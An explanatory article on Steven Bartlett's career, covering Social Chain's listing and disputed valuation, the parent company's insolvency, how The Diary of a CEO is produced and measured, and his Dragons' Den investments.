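# Steven Bartlett's career: from Social Chain to The Diary of a CEO

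## Social Chain: founding, stock-market listing and departure

Steven Bartlett (born 26 August 1992) is a British entrepreneur, investor and podcaster. He co-founded the social media marketing agency Social Chain in Manchester in 2014 and left it in 2020. He hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, an interview podcast he began in 2017, and has been an investor on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den* since 2021. Social Chain first made him known, and for a time his website credited him with founding a $600 million company. But two companies of very different size have used the name: the Manchester agency (Social Chain Limited), and The Social Chain AG, a listed German group that owned the agency and took most of its revenue from selling goods online. Much of the later argument about Bartlett's record comes from confusing the two.

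### Early life and Wallpark

Bartlett's family moved from Gaborone, Botswana, to Plymouth in south-west England when he was two. New Statesman (2022) described a childhood in "relative poverty" as the only black pupil at his school, where he ran small money-making schemes such as charging other children to attend his birthday parties. The school expelled him at 17 for poor attendance. He still got a place at Manchester Metropolitan University, though the magazine found it unclear how, and dropped out after one lecture. In 2013 he started Wallpark, an online message board for students, which he left to create Social Chain. Most of this story comes from Bartlett himself, who has told it many times. Platinum Media Group's *Steven Bartlett* (2023), a sceptical profile, called him "something of an enigma" up to the age of 22.

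### What the agency sold

Bartlett founded Social Chain with Dominic McGregor, who became its chief operating officer. The agency made social media advertising campaigns and ran influencer marketing, in which a brand pays people with large online followings to promote its products. The marketing company Brave Bison bought the agency nine years after it was founded, and Brave Bison's *Acquisition of Social Chain* (2023) listed Amazon, TikTok, KFC and Apple's Beats among the agency's clients.

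Unlike an ordinary agency, Social Chain also owned audiences. Its side of the later German group ran entertainment pages on social networks. Social Chain AG's *Investor Update* (2021) listed 15.1 million followers for the sports page Sporf, 11.7 million for Student Problems, 6.7 million for the gaming page GameByte and 6 million for Music Life. A client could therefore buy both a campaign and an audience for it from one supplier. The company could also see who followed the pages and test trends on them before advising a brand. The two founders were about 20 and had no record in advertising, so the audience they already controlled was presumably their best argument to clients. BusinessCloud put the pages' reach at more than two billion views a month, though such views are easy to collect and hard to compare. In a later article, BusinessCloud reported that Bartlett openly admitted to reusing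 material from Twitter, Tumblr and Reddit, and answered that others copied Social Chain's posts too.

The agency grew steadily but did not become large. Brave Bison put its revenue at £7.1 million in 2017 and an expected £13.8 million in 2022, average growth of 14% a year. At the end of that period, the agency had 122 staff and an adjusted operating loss of £0.1 million.

### The merger and the first listing

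The agency reached the stock market through a German holding company, The Social Chain Group AG, founded in 2018. According to Social Chain AG's *Konzernlagebericht*, its 2020 group management report, the holding company bought stakes in social media businesses and took in the English Social Chain companies on 1 June 2019. On 19 August, shareholders of the online retailer Lumaland AG voted to issue new Lumaland shares in exchange for the whole holding company. The exchange took effect in the autumn, and Lumaland renamed itself The Social Chain AG.

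The merged company's shares traded on the Düsseldorf exchange and on Xetra, the Frankfurt exchange's electronic trading system. Prolific North's *Social Chain goes public on German stock exchange* put the company's market capitalisation (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) at €186 million in October 2019. The share price at the time was about €21, which implies a little under nine million shares.

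Lumaland sold beanbags and mattresses and had revenue of €90 million in 2018, roughly eleven times the Manchester agency's 2017 revenue. Georg Kofler, who had founded the German broadcasters ProSieben and Premiere, was the largest shareholder, with 47%, and became chairman. Bartlett was co-chief executive with Wanja Oberhof, previously head of Lumaland. Prolific North also named a third co-chief executive, Holger Hansen, whom Bartlett does not mention in his own accounts.

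Lumaland was legally the buyer, but international accounting rules treated The Social Chain Group AG as the acquirer, an arrangement known as a reverse acquisition. The consolidated accounts for 2019 therefore include only three months of Lumaland's sales, which is why they show revenue of just €35.5 million and why growth rates measured from that year look so high.

### Departure

Within a year, the new group bought stakes in the food retailer KoRo, the home-goods brand Urbanara, a supplements supplier and two German agencies, and it announced a deal for A4D, a Californian marketing firm. Pawinska Sims (2020) reported on 17 August 2020 that Bartlett and McGregor were leaving and that neither had given a reason.

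Bartlett gave his account of leaving in February 2023, in a LinkedIn post that BusinessCloud reprinted. He wrote that in 2019 he had proposed to the board that the group split in two, separating its five to ten marketing agencies from its roughly 20 e-commerce companies. He said the board disagreed, and he resigned so that the company could have "one unified vision". If he meant the board of the listed company, he was asking to undo the merger within about three months of completing it. The group later kept buying retailers and sold off agencies, which fits his account fairly well. No one else involved appears to have publicly confirmed the boardroom disagreement.

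The share price barely moved while Bartlett was there. In August 2020, the month he left, the group raised €10.1 million by issuing about 519,000 new shares at about €19.50 each, slightly below the October 2019 price.

### The Prime Standard listing and the $600 million

On 12 November 2021, The Social Chain AG moved up to the Prime Standard, the segment of the Frankfurt exchange with the strictest disclosure rules. Bartlett, who had left his job 15 months earlier, rang the bell, according to TheBusinessDesk's article *Social Chain makes ‘groundbreaking’ debut in the premium segment*. The article also reports 11.4 million existing shares and 2.8 million new ones. The new shares were part of the payment for DS Group, a German retail and brand business that the group was taking over.

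The first share price was €54. Deutsche Börse's *The Social Chain AG*, the exchange operator's record of the listing, gives 11,492,043 shares and a market capitalisation of €620.6 million. That was about $710 million or £530 million at that week's exchange rates, so "$600 million" is if anything low for the group on that day, while the "£600 million" that some of the British press used is too high.

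The sum should not include the 2.8 million new shares, because they did not yet exist. McDermott Will & Emery (2021), the law firm that advised the bank handling the listing, wrote that the company would not issue them until December. Including them would have raised the total to about €775 million. Twelve days later, the company did include them. Social Chain AG (2021) projected 15.5 million shares after the DS Group deal and a further cash issue, worth around €711 million at that day's price of €45.90. By then the price had fallen 15% from its first quotation, and the original 11.5 million shares were worth about €527 million. According to the same release, the market capitalisation had been €238 million a year earlier, three months after Bartlett's departure.

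### The agency's sale for £7.7 million

On 3 February 2023 Brave Bison announced that it was buying Social Chain Limited from The Social Chain AG for £7.7 million. It would pay up to £9.5 million more over three years. For the full amount to be due, Social Chain, which had just about broken even, would need annual operating profits (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) above £3.2 million, then £4 million, then £4.8 million.

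The $600 million valuation covered mattress, food and homeware retailers as well as agencies in several countries, and it reflected investors' hopes for all of them. The gap of nearly 99% between that figure and the price Brave Bison paid for the Manchester agency therefore doesn't measure the agency's own loss of value. The agency brought in less than 10% of the parent's revenue, and Brave Bison called it a "non-core division". Social Chain AG's *Annual Report 2021* gives revenue of €312.7 million, so investors at the listing were paying just under €2 for each euro of yearly sales. At that rate, the agency's £13.8 million of sales would have been worth roughly £27 million, about 5% of the whole. Brave Bison paid less, at 56 pence per pound of sales before any later payments, which may reflect the lack of profit, the market's fall since 2021 or a seller in need of cash.

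The £7.7 million went to the parent company. Bartlett wrote that all his equity had been in the listed group, so neither this figure nor the $600 million is a good measure of what he made from Social Chain.

### The dispute with The Times

Commentators on Twitter were already arguing about the sale when The Times published an investigation by its enterprise editor, James Hurley, on 13 February 2023, headlined "Why Steven Bartlett is not the tycoon he claimed". According to Prolific North's summary, Hurley reported that Bartlett had left before the group reached its peak value and that his role as co-chief executive had been "largely ceremonial", citing financial data from Refinitiv and a former employee. He also reported that Bartlett had owned less than a quarter of the Manchester group at the time of the merger. Hurley suggested that the valuation "may owe more to mattresses and a wealthy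 65-year-old media tycoon", meaning Kofler, than to Bartlett's leadership.

After Bartlett made a legal complaint, The Times briefly took the article down, then restored an edited version with a note about the complaint. It later added a paragraph, which Prolific North reproduced, reporting Bartlett's statement that he still held a "significant" shareholding in The Social Chain AG. Bartlett had also told the paper that when the company reached the $600 million valuation, he was under contract to it for strategic work, including work on the Prime Standard listing, and had received a further package of virtual shares or options for this work. The Times amended the article accordingly but kept its headline claim. Neither side appears to have disclosed how the complaint ended.

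Oberhof had defended Bartlett on Twitter a week before the article, calling the discussion "gaga". He wrote that the two had scaled the business together and that Bartlett was "essential to bringing it to EUR 650 mn valuation". Oberhof ran the company throughout and knew better than any journalist who did what, but he was also defending his own record. Prolific North had doubts about the other side too, because the Times article relied heavily on social media posts by Timothy Armoo, founder of the rival agency Fanbytes.

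The group's filing gives The Times some support. For the 2020 financial year, Social Chain AG named Oberhof as the only member of its management board, the body that legally runs a German public company. A finance chief joined in March 2021. The filing does not list Bartlett, who had held the title of co-chief executive until August 2020. However, the company may have described the board at year-end, and a person can do real work without a seat on it, so the claim that his role was "largely ceremonial" remains unproven. Brave Bison, which was not involved in the dispute, credited Bartlett with founding the agency and Kofler and Oberhof with founding the German parent.

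Naomi Timperley, a technology commentator in the north of England whom TheBusinessDesk quoted in *Steven Bartlett row*, objected to Bartlett "saying publicly" that he had sold a £600 million business. The claim on his website was that he had founded one, which is defensible only if founding the agency counts as founding everything that later merged with it. On *Dragons' Den* he said that he had "built a £300 million business at 28 years old", a line that Platinum Media Group also quoted. He turned 28 nine days after the news of his departure, and the group's market capitalisation was still only about £210 million in November 2020. If he meant a valuation, the group can only have reached it after he left.

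### How much revenue the group had when he left

In the LinkedIn post, Bartlett also claimed that the group was "generating in excess of $300m in revenues" when he left. Deutsche Börse's *The Social Chain AG new in the Frankfurt Stock Exchange's Prime Standard* (2021) gives revenues of €130 million for all of 2020, or roughly $149 million, about half of what he claimed.

Pro-forma accounting probably explains the difference. Ordinary consolidated accounts include a subsidiary's sales only from the day the group acquires it. Pro-forma figures count sales from 1 January for every company in the group at the end of the year, regardless of when it was acquired. This gives a better idea of the current size of a business that grows by acquisition, but it includes sales made under previous owners. The Social Chain AG published several versions of its 2020 figures, and its auditors did not examine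 the pro-forma ones.

| Revenue for 2020 | Euros | Dollars, at about $1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated accounts | €130.3m | $149m |
| Pro forma, in the same management report | €185.8m | $212m |
| The same, plus the US firms A4D and Coral | €222m | $253m |
| Pro forma, in the investor presentation of March 2021 | €229.4m | $262m |
| Bartlett's figure | | over $300m |

Most of the first increase comes from Clasen Bio, an organic food supplier with yearly sales of €57 million. A4D adds €31 million, and Coral, a toothpaste company, adds €5 million. The group controlled A4D and Coral through voting agreements but indirectly owned only 5% of A4D and 25% of Coral, and it left both out of its consolidated accounts.

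Pro-forma accounting closes about three quarters of the gap, but even the highest figure is below $300 million. That figure is also too high for August 2020, because it includes Clasen Bio, which the group acquired on 31 December, four months after Bartlett had left. Without Clasen, the presentation's total drops to about $197 million. Other figures from that summer are similar. Social Chain AG (2020) reported pro-forma revenue of €88.1 million for the first half of the year, or about $200 million at an annual rate, and Pawinska Sims gave a forecast of $200 million for the year when she reported the founders' exit. The group's revenue passed $300 million in 2021.

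Bartlett's other figure, about $80 million for the agencies' share of revenue in the year he stepped down, is better supported. The investor presentation lists €66.4 million ($76 million) for the social media business in 2020. The consolidated accounts list only €26.6 million, so he was evidently using pro-forma figures. He did the same on the day of the Prime Standard listing, when he wrote of "$700m of revenue this year". The company then expected €620 million, including a full year of DS Group, but its consolidated revenue for 2021 was half that.

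### The parent's insolvency

In the same February 2023 post, Bartlett said the parent was, by all accounts, in "healthy transition" under Kofler, who had taken over as chief executive. The company had never been financially comfortable. In 2020 it lost €25.7 million, and its operations used €24.7 million in cash. Buying DS Group then took €100 million in cash on top of the new shares. SdK's *Social Chain Newsletter 1*, from a German association of small shareholders, put the group's debt at €200 million at the end of 2022. It said the disposals of April and May 2023, which included a mattress maker and the stake in KoRo, looked like a fire sale.

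In July the management board concluded that the company could no longer expect to survive, and Kofler resigned immediately, as Basic Thinking (2023) reported. On 25 July The Social Chain AG applied to a Berlin court for insolvency under self-administration, which keeps management in place under a trustee's supervision. Its restructuring lawyers, GÖRG (2023), said it applied because it could no longer secure the money it needed to keep operating. According to a notice from the Frankfurt Stock Exchange (2023), the exchange withdrew the company's Prime Standard admission on 9 August, 21 months after Bartlett had rung the bell.

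DS Group, the largest acquisition, was sold back to Ralf Dümmel, the retail entrepreneur associated with it, and other existing shareholders, according to Social Chain AG's *Creditors’ meeting approves the sale of DS Group* (2023). GÖRG reported that the creditors' vote was unanimous. The insolvency proceedings took almost three more years to finish. Social Chain AG's *Einreichung eines Insolvenzplans* (2026) announced an insolvency plan in June 2026, and its *Rechtskraft des Insolvenzplans / Beendigung des Insolvenzverfahrens* (2026) gave notice on 16 October 2026 that the plan was legally binding and the proceedings were over. The Manchester agency had left the group in February 2023, five months before the collapse. The "significant" shareholding that Bartlett told The Times he had kept was in the German parent.

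## How The Diary of a CEO grew and how it is made

Bartlett started *The Diary of a CEO* while he was still running Social Chain. In the first episode, released on 29 September 2017, he read alone from his diary about what it takes to be an entrepreneur. According to a press release from FlightStory, the media company that now produces the show, he began recording in a Manchester bedroom on a cheap microphone with a sock over it, for about 40 listeners, many of them friends (Podnews, *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast*, 2026).

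After five solo episodes, Bartlett interviewed Mark Stringer, head of the web design agency Ahoy, and interviews gradually became the format. For about three years, he released episodes irregularly and only in audio. In a 2024 interview at the Podcast Movement conference, published by Podcast Business Journal, he said the audience in that period was about 1,000 people a month.

In 2020, the year he left Social Chain, Bartlett began publishing a full video episode on YouTube every week. An earlier company release, Flight Studio's *Stephen Bartlett's Diary of a CEO hits one billion milestone*, puts the move to video in 2019. The YouTube channel dates from 2019, so he probably opened it then and began publishing weekly a year later.

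### Why it grew

Bartlett credits the show's growth to regular releases and video. He said its monthly audience was flat for three years, then rose steeply to about 40 million by 2024. He values video mostly because it provides clips for social media, and he calls ten clips from an hour-long episode "10 front doors into my podcast".

Regular releases and video began at the same time, so his graph doesn't show their separate effects. A lot else also changed in 2020, when he no longer had a company to run and the pandemic kept much of his potential audience at home.

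The YouTube figures also suggest that the show's fastest growth came after 2020. The notes for *How I Helped Grow Diary of a CEO to 14M Subscribers*, an episode of The Nathan Barry Show with Grace Miller, FlightStory's Head of Failure and Experimentation, describe growth from 100,000 to 14 million subscribers in four years. The channel had about 14 million at the end of 2025, which would put the 100,000 mark near the end of 2021, more than a year after weekly video began. Of the 576 million views the main channel had by November 2024, 307 million came in 2024.

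Bartlett joined *Dragons' Den* in 2021, and in February 2022 he interviewed Matt Hancock, who had resigned as UK health secretary the previous summer. Jack Sylvester, the show's executive director, told the Podnews Weekly Review (2024), a podcast about the podcast industry, that the Hancock interview changed how the public saw the show. Boris Johnson later appeared on it too. Fame probably attracted guests who made the show better known, which is a separate source of growth from publishing every Monday.

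Bartlett could also advertise the show for free to an unusually large audience. By November 2024, his personal Instagram, LinkedIn and Facebook accounts had 8.7 million followers combined, more than the show's YouTube channel had subscribers. Many of those followers presumably found him through the podcast, but he had also spent six years at an agency whose business was making social media posts spread, experience most weekly video podcasters lack.

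The evidence that clips lead people to full episodes is mixed. Flight Studio counted 309 million views on TikTok in 2024, about as many as on the main YouTube channel, but only 3 million on the separate YouTube channel for clips. If clips do bring people to episodes, they do so mostly from platforms other than YouTube. The company does not appear to have published how many people go on to an episode after watching a clip.

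An experiment in doubling the show's content backfired, according to Miller's interview. In 2026 the show was publishing about two full episodes a week, 87 in ten months.

### Choosing and preparing a guest

Sylvester said a guest is booked only if Bartlett is interested in the topic, the guest is an expert who can talk about it well, and the audience wants to hear about it, though he added that booking was not entirely his area. On an early visit, for instance, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat wanted to discuss his book on AI, but Bartlett steered him to an earlier one on happiness.

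The bookers also look for what they call outliers, people who are not famous but whose interviews do much better than others on the same channels. At a company event, Bartlett gave the neuroscientist Tara Swart as an example. The team has built software to find such people, ideally before any other large show does. This is a sensible way to find people who can hold an audience, but it doesn't measure whether they are right, so the bookers have to judge that themselves.

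Bartlett describes his own interest as non-negotiable. He said a month of booking "another bloody gut microbiome expert" for the views would make him quit podcasting. The three-test rule also requires audience interest, and Sylvester said the show will drop a topic Bartlett likes if the audience does not want it.

Before the recording, Bartlett gets a document of 20 to 30 pages. The first five or six pages contain data, and most of the rest covers the guest's life, work and previous interviews.

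The team also adjusts the room. For a replica set in the United States, Sylvester bought chairs with arms, and guests slouched in them. The team went back to armless chairs, and he thought the conversations improved at once. The team began to worry about carbon dioxide after James Nestor, author of *Breath*, brought a monitor into the soundproofed studio. Bartlett recalled a reading of 1,500 parts per million and said, citing a Guardian article, that anything above 1,000 affects the mind like a pint of beer. The team now runs the air conditioning during recordings, but keeps it as low as possible because the microphones pick up the noise.

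The evidence for both changes is that people felt the difference. Bartlett also makes them because he believes, following David Brailsford, the former head of British cycling, that small improvements make a team feel it is making progress. By this reasoning, a change can be worth making even if no viewer notices it. He told the conference, to applause, that a colleague had announced a new studio air freshener to the whole company.

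During the interview, Bartlett keeps a thumb near a trackpad glued under the table. When the guest says something interesting, Bartlett presses the trackpad to save the remark so the team can test it as a way of framing the episode.

### PreWatch and the edit

Before release, a test audience watches the episode on PreWatch, a tool that two developers built for the show around Christmas 2023. One of them had made similar tools for the YouTuber MrBeast. The testers sign confidentiality agreements and watch on a page with no suggested videos to distract them. In the first version, they pressed the space bar whenever something interested them, and the editors saw a spike wherever many people had pressed it.

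The team then realised that testers might be listening while doing something else and pressing the bar now and then, so the developers added eye-tracking. With the tester's permission, the webcam records whether their eyes are on the screen, and the editors get a graph of attention across the episode.

Accounts of the panel's size differ. Bartlett said in 2024 that 1,000 people watch each episode, while Sylvester said the same year that the whole pool was about 300. The notes to The Colin & Samir Show's *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's #1 Show* refer to "thousands of viewers". The panel may have changed size, or Bartlett may have rounded up.

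An editor can trust a spike more when the panel has more viewers. In Sylvester's illustration, six of ten viewers press the bar at the same point, which is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 300 viewers the margin is five or six percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it is about three. Even in a large panel, people who know a camera is tracking their eyes probably look at the screen more than people at home do.

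Editors use the graph to cut an episode so that fewer viewers stop watching. Bartlett reasons that platforms recommend videos that people keep watching, so a tighter edit reaches more people. Sylvester said the data "informs us" but does not determine every cut, because a dull passage may contain the context for an interesting one.

He also acknowledged that the team had never released an uncut recording, so it could not know whether viewers would have stayed without the edits. Good retention on edited episodes might be due to PreWatch, or simply to having a guest like the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman talk for three hours.

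The company also applied its methods to other people's shows, which partly tested whether they worked without Bartlett. The first was *We Need To Talk*, hosted by the matchmaker Paul Brunson. Sylvester said that copying the format exactly did not work and that the team had to adapt it to the host. *Spotify's Top 50 UK Podcasts* (Bowie, 2025) still lists the show seventh for 2025. That suggests the methods have some value without Bartlett as host, although the company had picked Brunson because he had already done unusually well as a guest on *The Diary of a CEO*.

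### Titles, thumbnails and the complaint about fear

Bartlett's team does the most testing on the title and the thumbnail, the small picture people see before deciding whether to click. In a split test, a platform shows different versions to different groups of users, and the publisher keeps the one that does best. Bartlett estimated that his team tests each episode in 400 ways before release, down to the thumbnail's colour and the use of quotation marks.

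He said that an exclamation mark at the end of a title adds 0.2% to the click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. This is believable if he meant percentage points. Assuming one person in 20 normally clicks, a reliable test would then need to show each version about 190,000 times, which is easy for a channel of this size. If he meant 0.2% of the usual rate, each version would need around 76 million showings, more than a single episode is likely to get. He also said he had seen something like a wrong title or thumbnail make a 1,900% difference in clicks, a factor of twenty, but he did not name the episode.

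*From credibility to clickbait* (Lee, 2026), published in the trade publication Mediaweek in June 2026, criticised where this leads through an interview with Matt Lakajev, founder of Seven Figure Creators. Lakajev argued that people notice danger before they have formed a conscious thought, so a publisher who keeps choosing the best-performing title will drift towards fear. If a publisher split-tests forever, he said, "it'll either be World War III or porn". His example was an episode with the geopolitical commentator Jiang Xueqin, which he said was packaged as an announcement of world war although Jiang does not say that in the conversation.

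If frightening titles get more clicks, and titles are chosen by clicks, they will become more frightening even if no one intends it. But testing only compares titles that someone has written, and an editor can decline to write an alarming one. The outcome also depends on what is measured, because a misleading title may get more clicks but less viewing time when disappointed viewers leave. Bartlett says he cares about both, and his exclamation-mark result shows that clicks are at least part of how he judges titles.

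The article includes no reply from the show. The closest thing to a defence is Sylvester's remark about data informing decisions, but he made it 20 months earlier, about PreWatch and editing. It reasonably describes how an editor treats a dull passage that later sections depend on. No later section depends on a title, so there is no similar reason to keep a dull but accurate one.

Neither side has much evidence. Lakajev offered one episode and no count of titles over time, and the team has described its tests without publishing checkable results. The title of Bartlett's October 2026 interview with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, ended with "They Found 500 Bodies!" This does little to weaken the criticism, but it is also only one example, and the subject was a war. A fair test would compare several years of titles with the alternatives that lost in testing, which only the company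 has.

### Dubbing

The newest part of the show's production is dubbing with AI voices. Zelenskyy spoke Ukrainian in his interview, with two human interpreters, and the company then used AI voices to release the episode in more than 20 languages. It had over 7 million views in ten days. The show now dubs every episode this way, and Bartlett has called translation "an incredible unlock".

FlightStory's figures partly support him. In the first ten months of 2026, 261 million YouTube views, or 23% of the total, were on audio tracks in languages other than English, most often Spanish, followed by Russian, German, Portuguese and French. The channel's views rose by about 632 million compared with the same months of 2025. Even if there had been no dubbed views in 2025 and none of the 2026 dubbed views would have happened in English, dubbing would explain only about two fifths of the rise, so most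 of the growth came from people listening in English.

### How large the audience is

In November 2024 the company announced that the show had reached one billion "views and listens" across Apple, Spotify and YouTube since it began. YouTube accounted for about 576 million of these, leaving about 424 million for the two audio-led platforms. The total combines different measures, since a podcast download is a file sent to an app, whether or not anyone plays it, while a view requires someone to start a video.

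From January to 30 October 2026, the channel had 1.03 billion YouTube views, compared with 399 million in the first ten months of 2025. These totals include Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips. Since the end of March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short as soon as it starts to play, so the two years are not quite comparable. The same release also gives a total of 1.118 billion for a period one day longer. The channel averaged about 3.4 million views a day, so the 1.03 billion and 1.118 billion figures must come from different ways of counting.

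Outside estimates are lower than FlightStory's. Podscribe, a podcast measurement firm, estimated that the show had 63.9 million downloads and YouTube views combined in August 2026. FlightStory's total works out at about 103 million a month on YouTube alone. Shorts are the most likely reason for the difference.

Podscribe's rankings also depend on the measure used. Podscribe ranked *The Diary of a CEO* first by average audience per episode in March 2026, with about 3.3 million, and again in July, with 4.4 million. But the American political show MeidasTouch led by monthly total in August, with 95.4 million, according to its owner MeidasTouch Network's announcement, *MeidasTouch Podcast Ranks #1 Podcast in the Industry for Monthly Downloads* (2026). Publishing often helps a show's monthly total but not its average per episode.

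Subscriber counts measure something else again. A subscriber has pressed a button once and may never come back, and the number depends partly on how well the host asks. According to The Colin & Samir Show, a ten-second change in how Bartlett asks viewers to subscribe tripled the response. (The same notes also call it a 300% increase, which would be a fourfold one.)

The channel grew from 14.2 million subscribers on 29 December 2025 to 21.3 million on 1 November 2026, just ahead of the American comedian Joe Rogan's interview show, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, at 21.2 million. FlightStory announced that Bartlett's show was the most-subscribed podcast on YouTube's podcast charts. YouTube rounds these counts to the nearest 100,000, so the real lead could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 200,000. FlightStory had also compared only the shows in YouTube's top 100 for the United States.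 On 13 November, Podnews' *Bartlett’s crown snatched* (2026) reported that an Indian show, *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani*, had 22.1 million subscribers to Bartlett's 21.9 million. Shamani's show may already have been ahead at the time of FlightStory's announcement.

The show has been steadier on Spotify. Spotify (2025) placed it second in the world for 2025, behind Rogan, and it held that position in the list published on 2 December 2026. *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) also ranks it sixth in the United States. *Comedy surges in Spotify Wrapped* (Bennett, 2026) reports that it came first in the UK, ahead of Rogan.

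Podnews' *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q3 2026* (2026) gives the opposite order, with Rogan first and Bartlett second, based on Edison Research's survey of weekly podcast listeners aged 15 and over. Bowie explained a year earlier that the two rankings differ because Edison covers listening everywhere, including YouTube, while Spotify counts only listening on Spotify, whose users differ from other people in age and taste.

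| Measure | What it counts | *The Diary of a CEO* | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 13 November 2026 | Subscribed accounts | 21.9m | Raj Shamani, 22.1m |
| Podscribe, July 2026 | Estimated downloads and views per episode | 4.4m | *The Diary of a CEO* |
| Podscribe, August 2026 | Estimated downloads and views in the month | 63.9m | MeidasTouch, 95.4m |
| Spotify, world, 2026 | Use of Spotify only | 2nd | Rogan |
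| Spotify, UK, 2026 | Use of Spotify only | 1st | *The Diary of a CEO* |
| Spotify, US, 2026 | Use of Spotify only | 6th | Rogan |
| Edison, UK, third quarter of 2026 | Reach among weekly podcast listeners | 2nd | Rogan |

It is unclear even what Spotify counts. The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Hits New Record as Spotify Reveals Most Popular Podcasts* (2025) reported that the 2025 ranking used the number of different people who had played at least two minutes or half of a show. Bowie read Spotify's note on its method as meaning minutes listened. Counting people would give longer shows no advantage, but counting minutes would favour both Bartlett and Rogan, because one person who finishes a two-hour interview would count as much as four who finish a half-hour programme.

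Rogan led Spotify's American list for 2026 but came third on Apple's, behind *Crime Junkie* and *The Daily* (Stern, 2026, *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026*). *The Diary of a CEO* is among the handful of largest podcasts in the world by nearly all of these measures, but a claim that it is the largest needs to specify a platform, a country and a date.

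## Dragons' Den, investments and the companies around the podcast

The podcast was still fairly small when the BBC chose Bartlett for *Dragons' Den* in 2021. On the programme, entrepreneurs ask a panel of wealthy investors, the "dragons", for a stated sum in return for a share of their business. The dragons use their own money and can share a deal. An entrepreneur who cannot raise the full sum leaves with nothing. A deal on screen is only an agreement in principle. The two sides then check each other's claims, and either can withdraw before signing.

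Bartlett got the job at 28, the youngest dragon so far, and first appeared in the 19th series, in early 2022. Prolific North's *Dragons' Den returns tonight* put his pledges at £3.5 million after "a few seasons". Peter Jones, who has been on the programme since it began in 2005, had pledged nearly £8 million.

Bartlett still appears to be on the programme. Mensah (2026), in *Dragon's Den return date confirmed by BBC*, listed him in the line-up for the second half of series 23, which ran from 20 August to 25 September 2026. In October, Ingham (2026), in *Tropic founder Susie Ma replaces Touker Suleyman on Dragons' Den*, reported that Suleyman's replacement, Ma, had joined existing dragons Bartlett, Jones and Deborah Meaden and had already filmed the next series, likely to air early in 2027.

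### What happened to the deals

Bartlett agreed to 24 deals on screen in the 2024 and 2025 series, alone or with other dragons. According to company records and the founders' later statements, 15 went through and four fell through. The outcome of the other five is unclear. He has therefore probably paid out less than the £3.5 million on deals made in the Den, although he has sometimes added money later.

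City AM's *How Steven Bartlett’s first Dragons’ Den investment collapsed* reported that Bartlett paid £150,000 in 2021 for 5% of Cheesegeek, a London cheese company, on condition that he got his money back within two years. The price valued the company at £3 million. When it collapsed, he still held 16,427 shares through Catena Capital, his private equity firm. The rescue that followed apparently brought in just £68,329, and shareholders are paid last from such money. He may have recovered his £150,000 before the collapse, since an investor can get the original sum back and keep the shares.

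Bartlett's supporters cite his deal with PerfectTed, which makes energy drinks from matcha, a powdered green tea. In an episode shown in March 2023, the founders accepted his offer of £25,000 for 5% of the company. Jones had offered to invest alongside him, but Jones's part of the deal did not go ahead.

If £25,000 buys 5%, the whole company is worth £500,000. By 2025 its valuation was around £140 million, or 280 times as much. If the stake were still 5%, it would be worth about £7 million.

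Bartlett's stake in PerfectTed is probably no longer 5%. When a company issues new shares to raise money, each existing shareholder owns a smaller part of it. If PerfectTed had raised money three times since the programme, each time selling new shares that made up 20% of the enlarged company, his stake would have shrunk to 5% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 2.56%. That would be worth about £3.6 million, 143 times what he paid.

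Bartlett also invested a further £1 million after the broadcast. This was about 98% of the money he put in, and he presumably paid a much higher price per share for it. The price does not appear to be public, but two examples show how much it matters:

| Company's value when he added £1m (including that money) | Share the £1m bought | His total share | Worth at £140m | Multiple of £1.025m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
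| £10m | 10% | 14.5% | £20.3m | about 20 |
| £20m | 5% | 9.75% | £13.7m | about 13 |

Both examples leave out dilution from other investors, which would lower the multiples. Even 13 times in about two years would be an excellent result, but it is far below 280. The gain is also only on paper until he sells, and it comes from the best of several dozen deals.

### The ear-seeds pitch

Another deal drew complaints about the programme and was never completed. In an episode the BBC broadcast on 18 January 2024, Giselle Boxer, a businesswoman from Sheffield, asked for £50,000 for 12.5% of Acu Seeds, which sells ear seeds. These are tiny beads stuck to the ears, which supporters say stimulate pressure points. Boxer credited ear seeds, along with acupuncture, Chinese herbs and her diet, with helping her recover from myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), or chronic fatigue syndrome, a long-term illness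 with no known cure. All six dragons in the episode made offers, and she chose Bartlett's.

The charity Action for ME organised an open letter to the chairs of two House of Commons committees, arguing that Giselle Boxer's pitch suggested ear seeds were "responsible for her recovery" and so were an effective treatment. According to the BBC's *Dragons' Den episode edited after ear seed complaints about Giselle Boxer pitch*, the broadcaster added a statement to the episode on its streaming service, iPlayer, that "Acu Seeds are not intended as a cure for any medical condition" and that viewers should take health concerns to a qualified healthcare provider.

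According to The Independent's *BBC reinstates Dragons’ Den episode with disclaimer after ear seeds complaints*, the BBC maintained that the seeds were "never described as a cure for ME" and that the programme was never intended to give medical advice. That answers a narrower complaint than the letter's. Viewers could connect Boxer's recovery with the product she was selling without hearing the word "cure", and six offers from investors made the product look more credible. The disclaimer corrects this for iPlayer viewers, but it came too late for the original audience.

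The campaigners complained mainly about how the BBC presented the pitch. Bartlett also drew criticism for agreeing to invest, although the deal later fell through.

### The companies he built

Bartlett's own businesses have moved from cryptocurrency technology towards companies that serve online creators. He co-founded thirdweb, which makes tools for building software on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In August 2022, thirdweb raised $24 million at a valuation of $160 million from investors including Haun Ventures, Shopify and Coinbase. If the valuation included the new money, those investors bought 15% of the company. That valuation is more than four years old, and Bartlett does not appear to have published the size of his stake, so it is a poor guide to what his stake is worth today.

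Sources date FlightStory to 2021 or 2023, probably because they mean different businesses with similar names. The 2021 date fits the original Flight Story company, which began in marketing, while 2023 fits both Flight Fund, the investment fund Bartlett announced that January, and the podcast studio that now uses the FlightStory name. Prolific North's *Huel and Zoe ads banned over undisclosed Steven Bartlett commercial links* reported that Flight Story owned shares in Huel, a meal-replacement brand, and that Flight Fund had invested in Zoe, a nutrition company.

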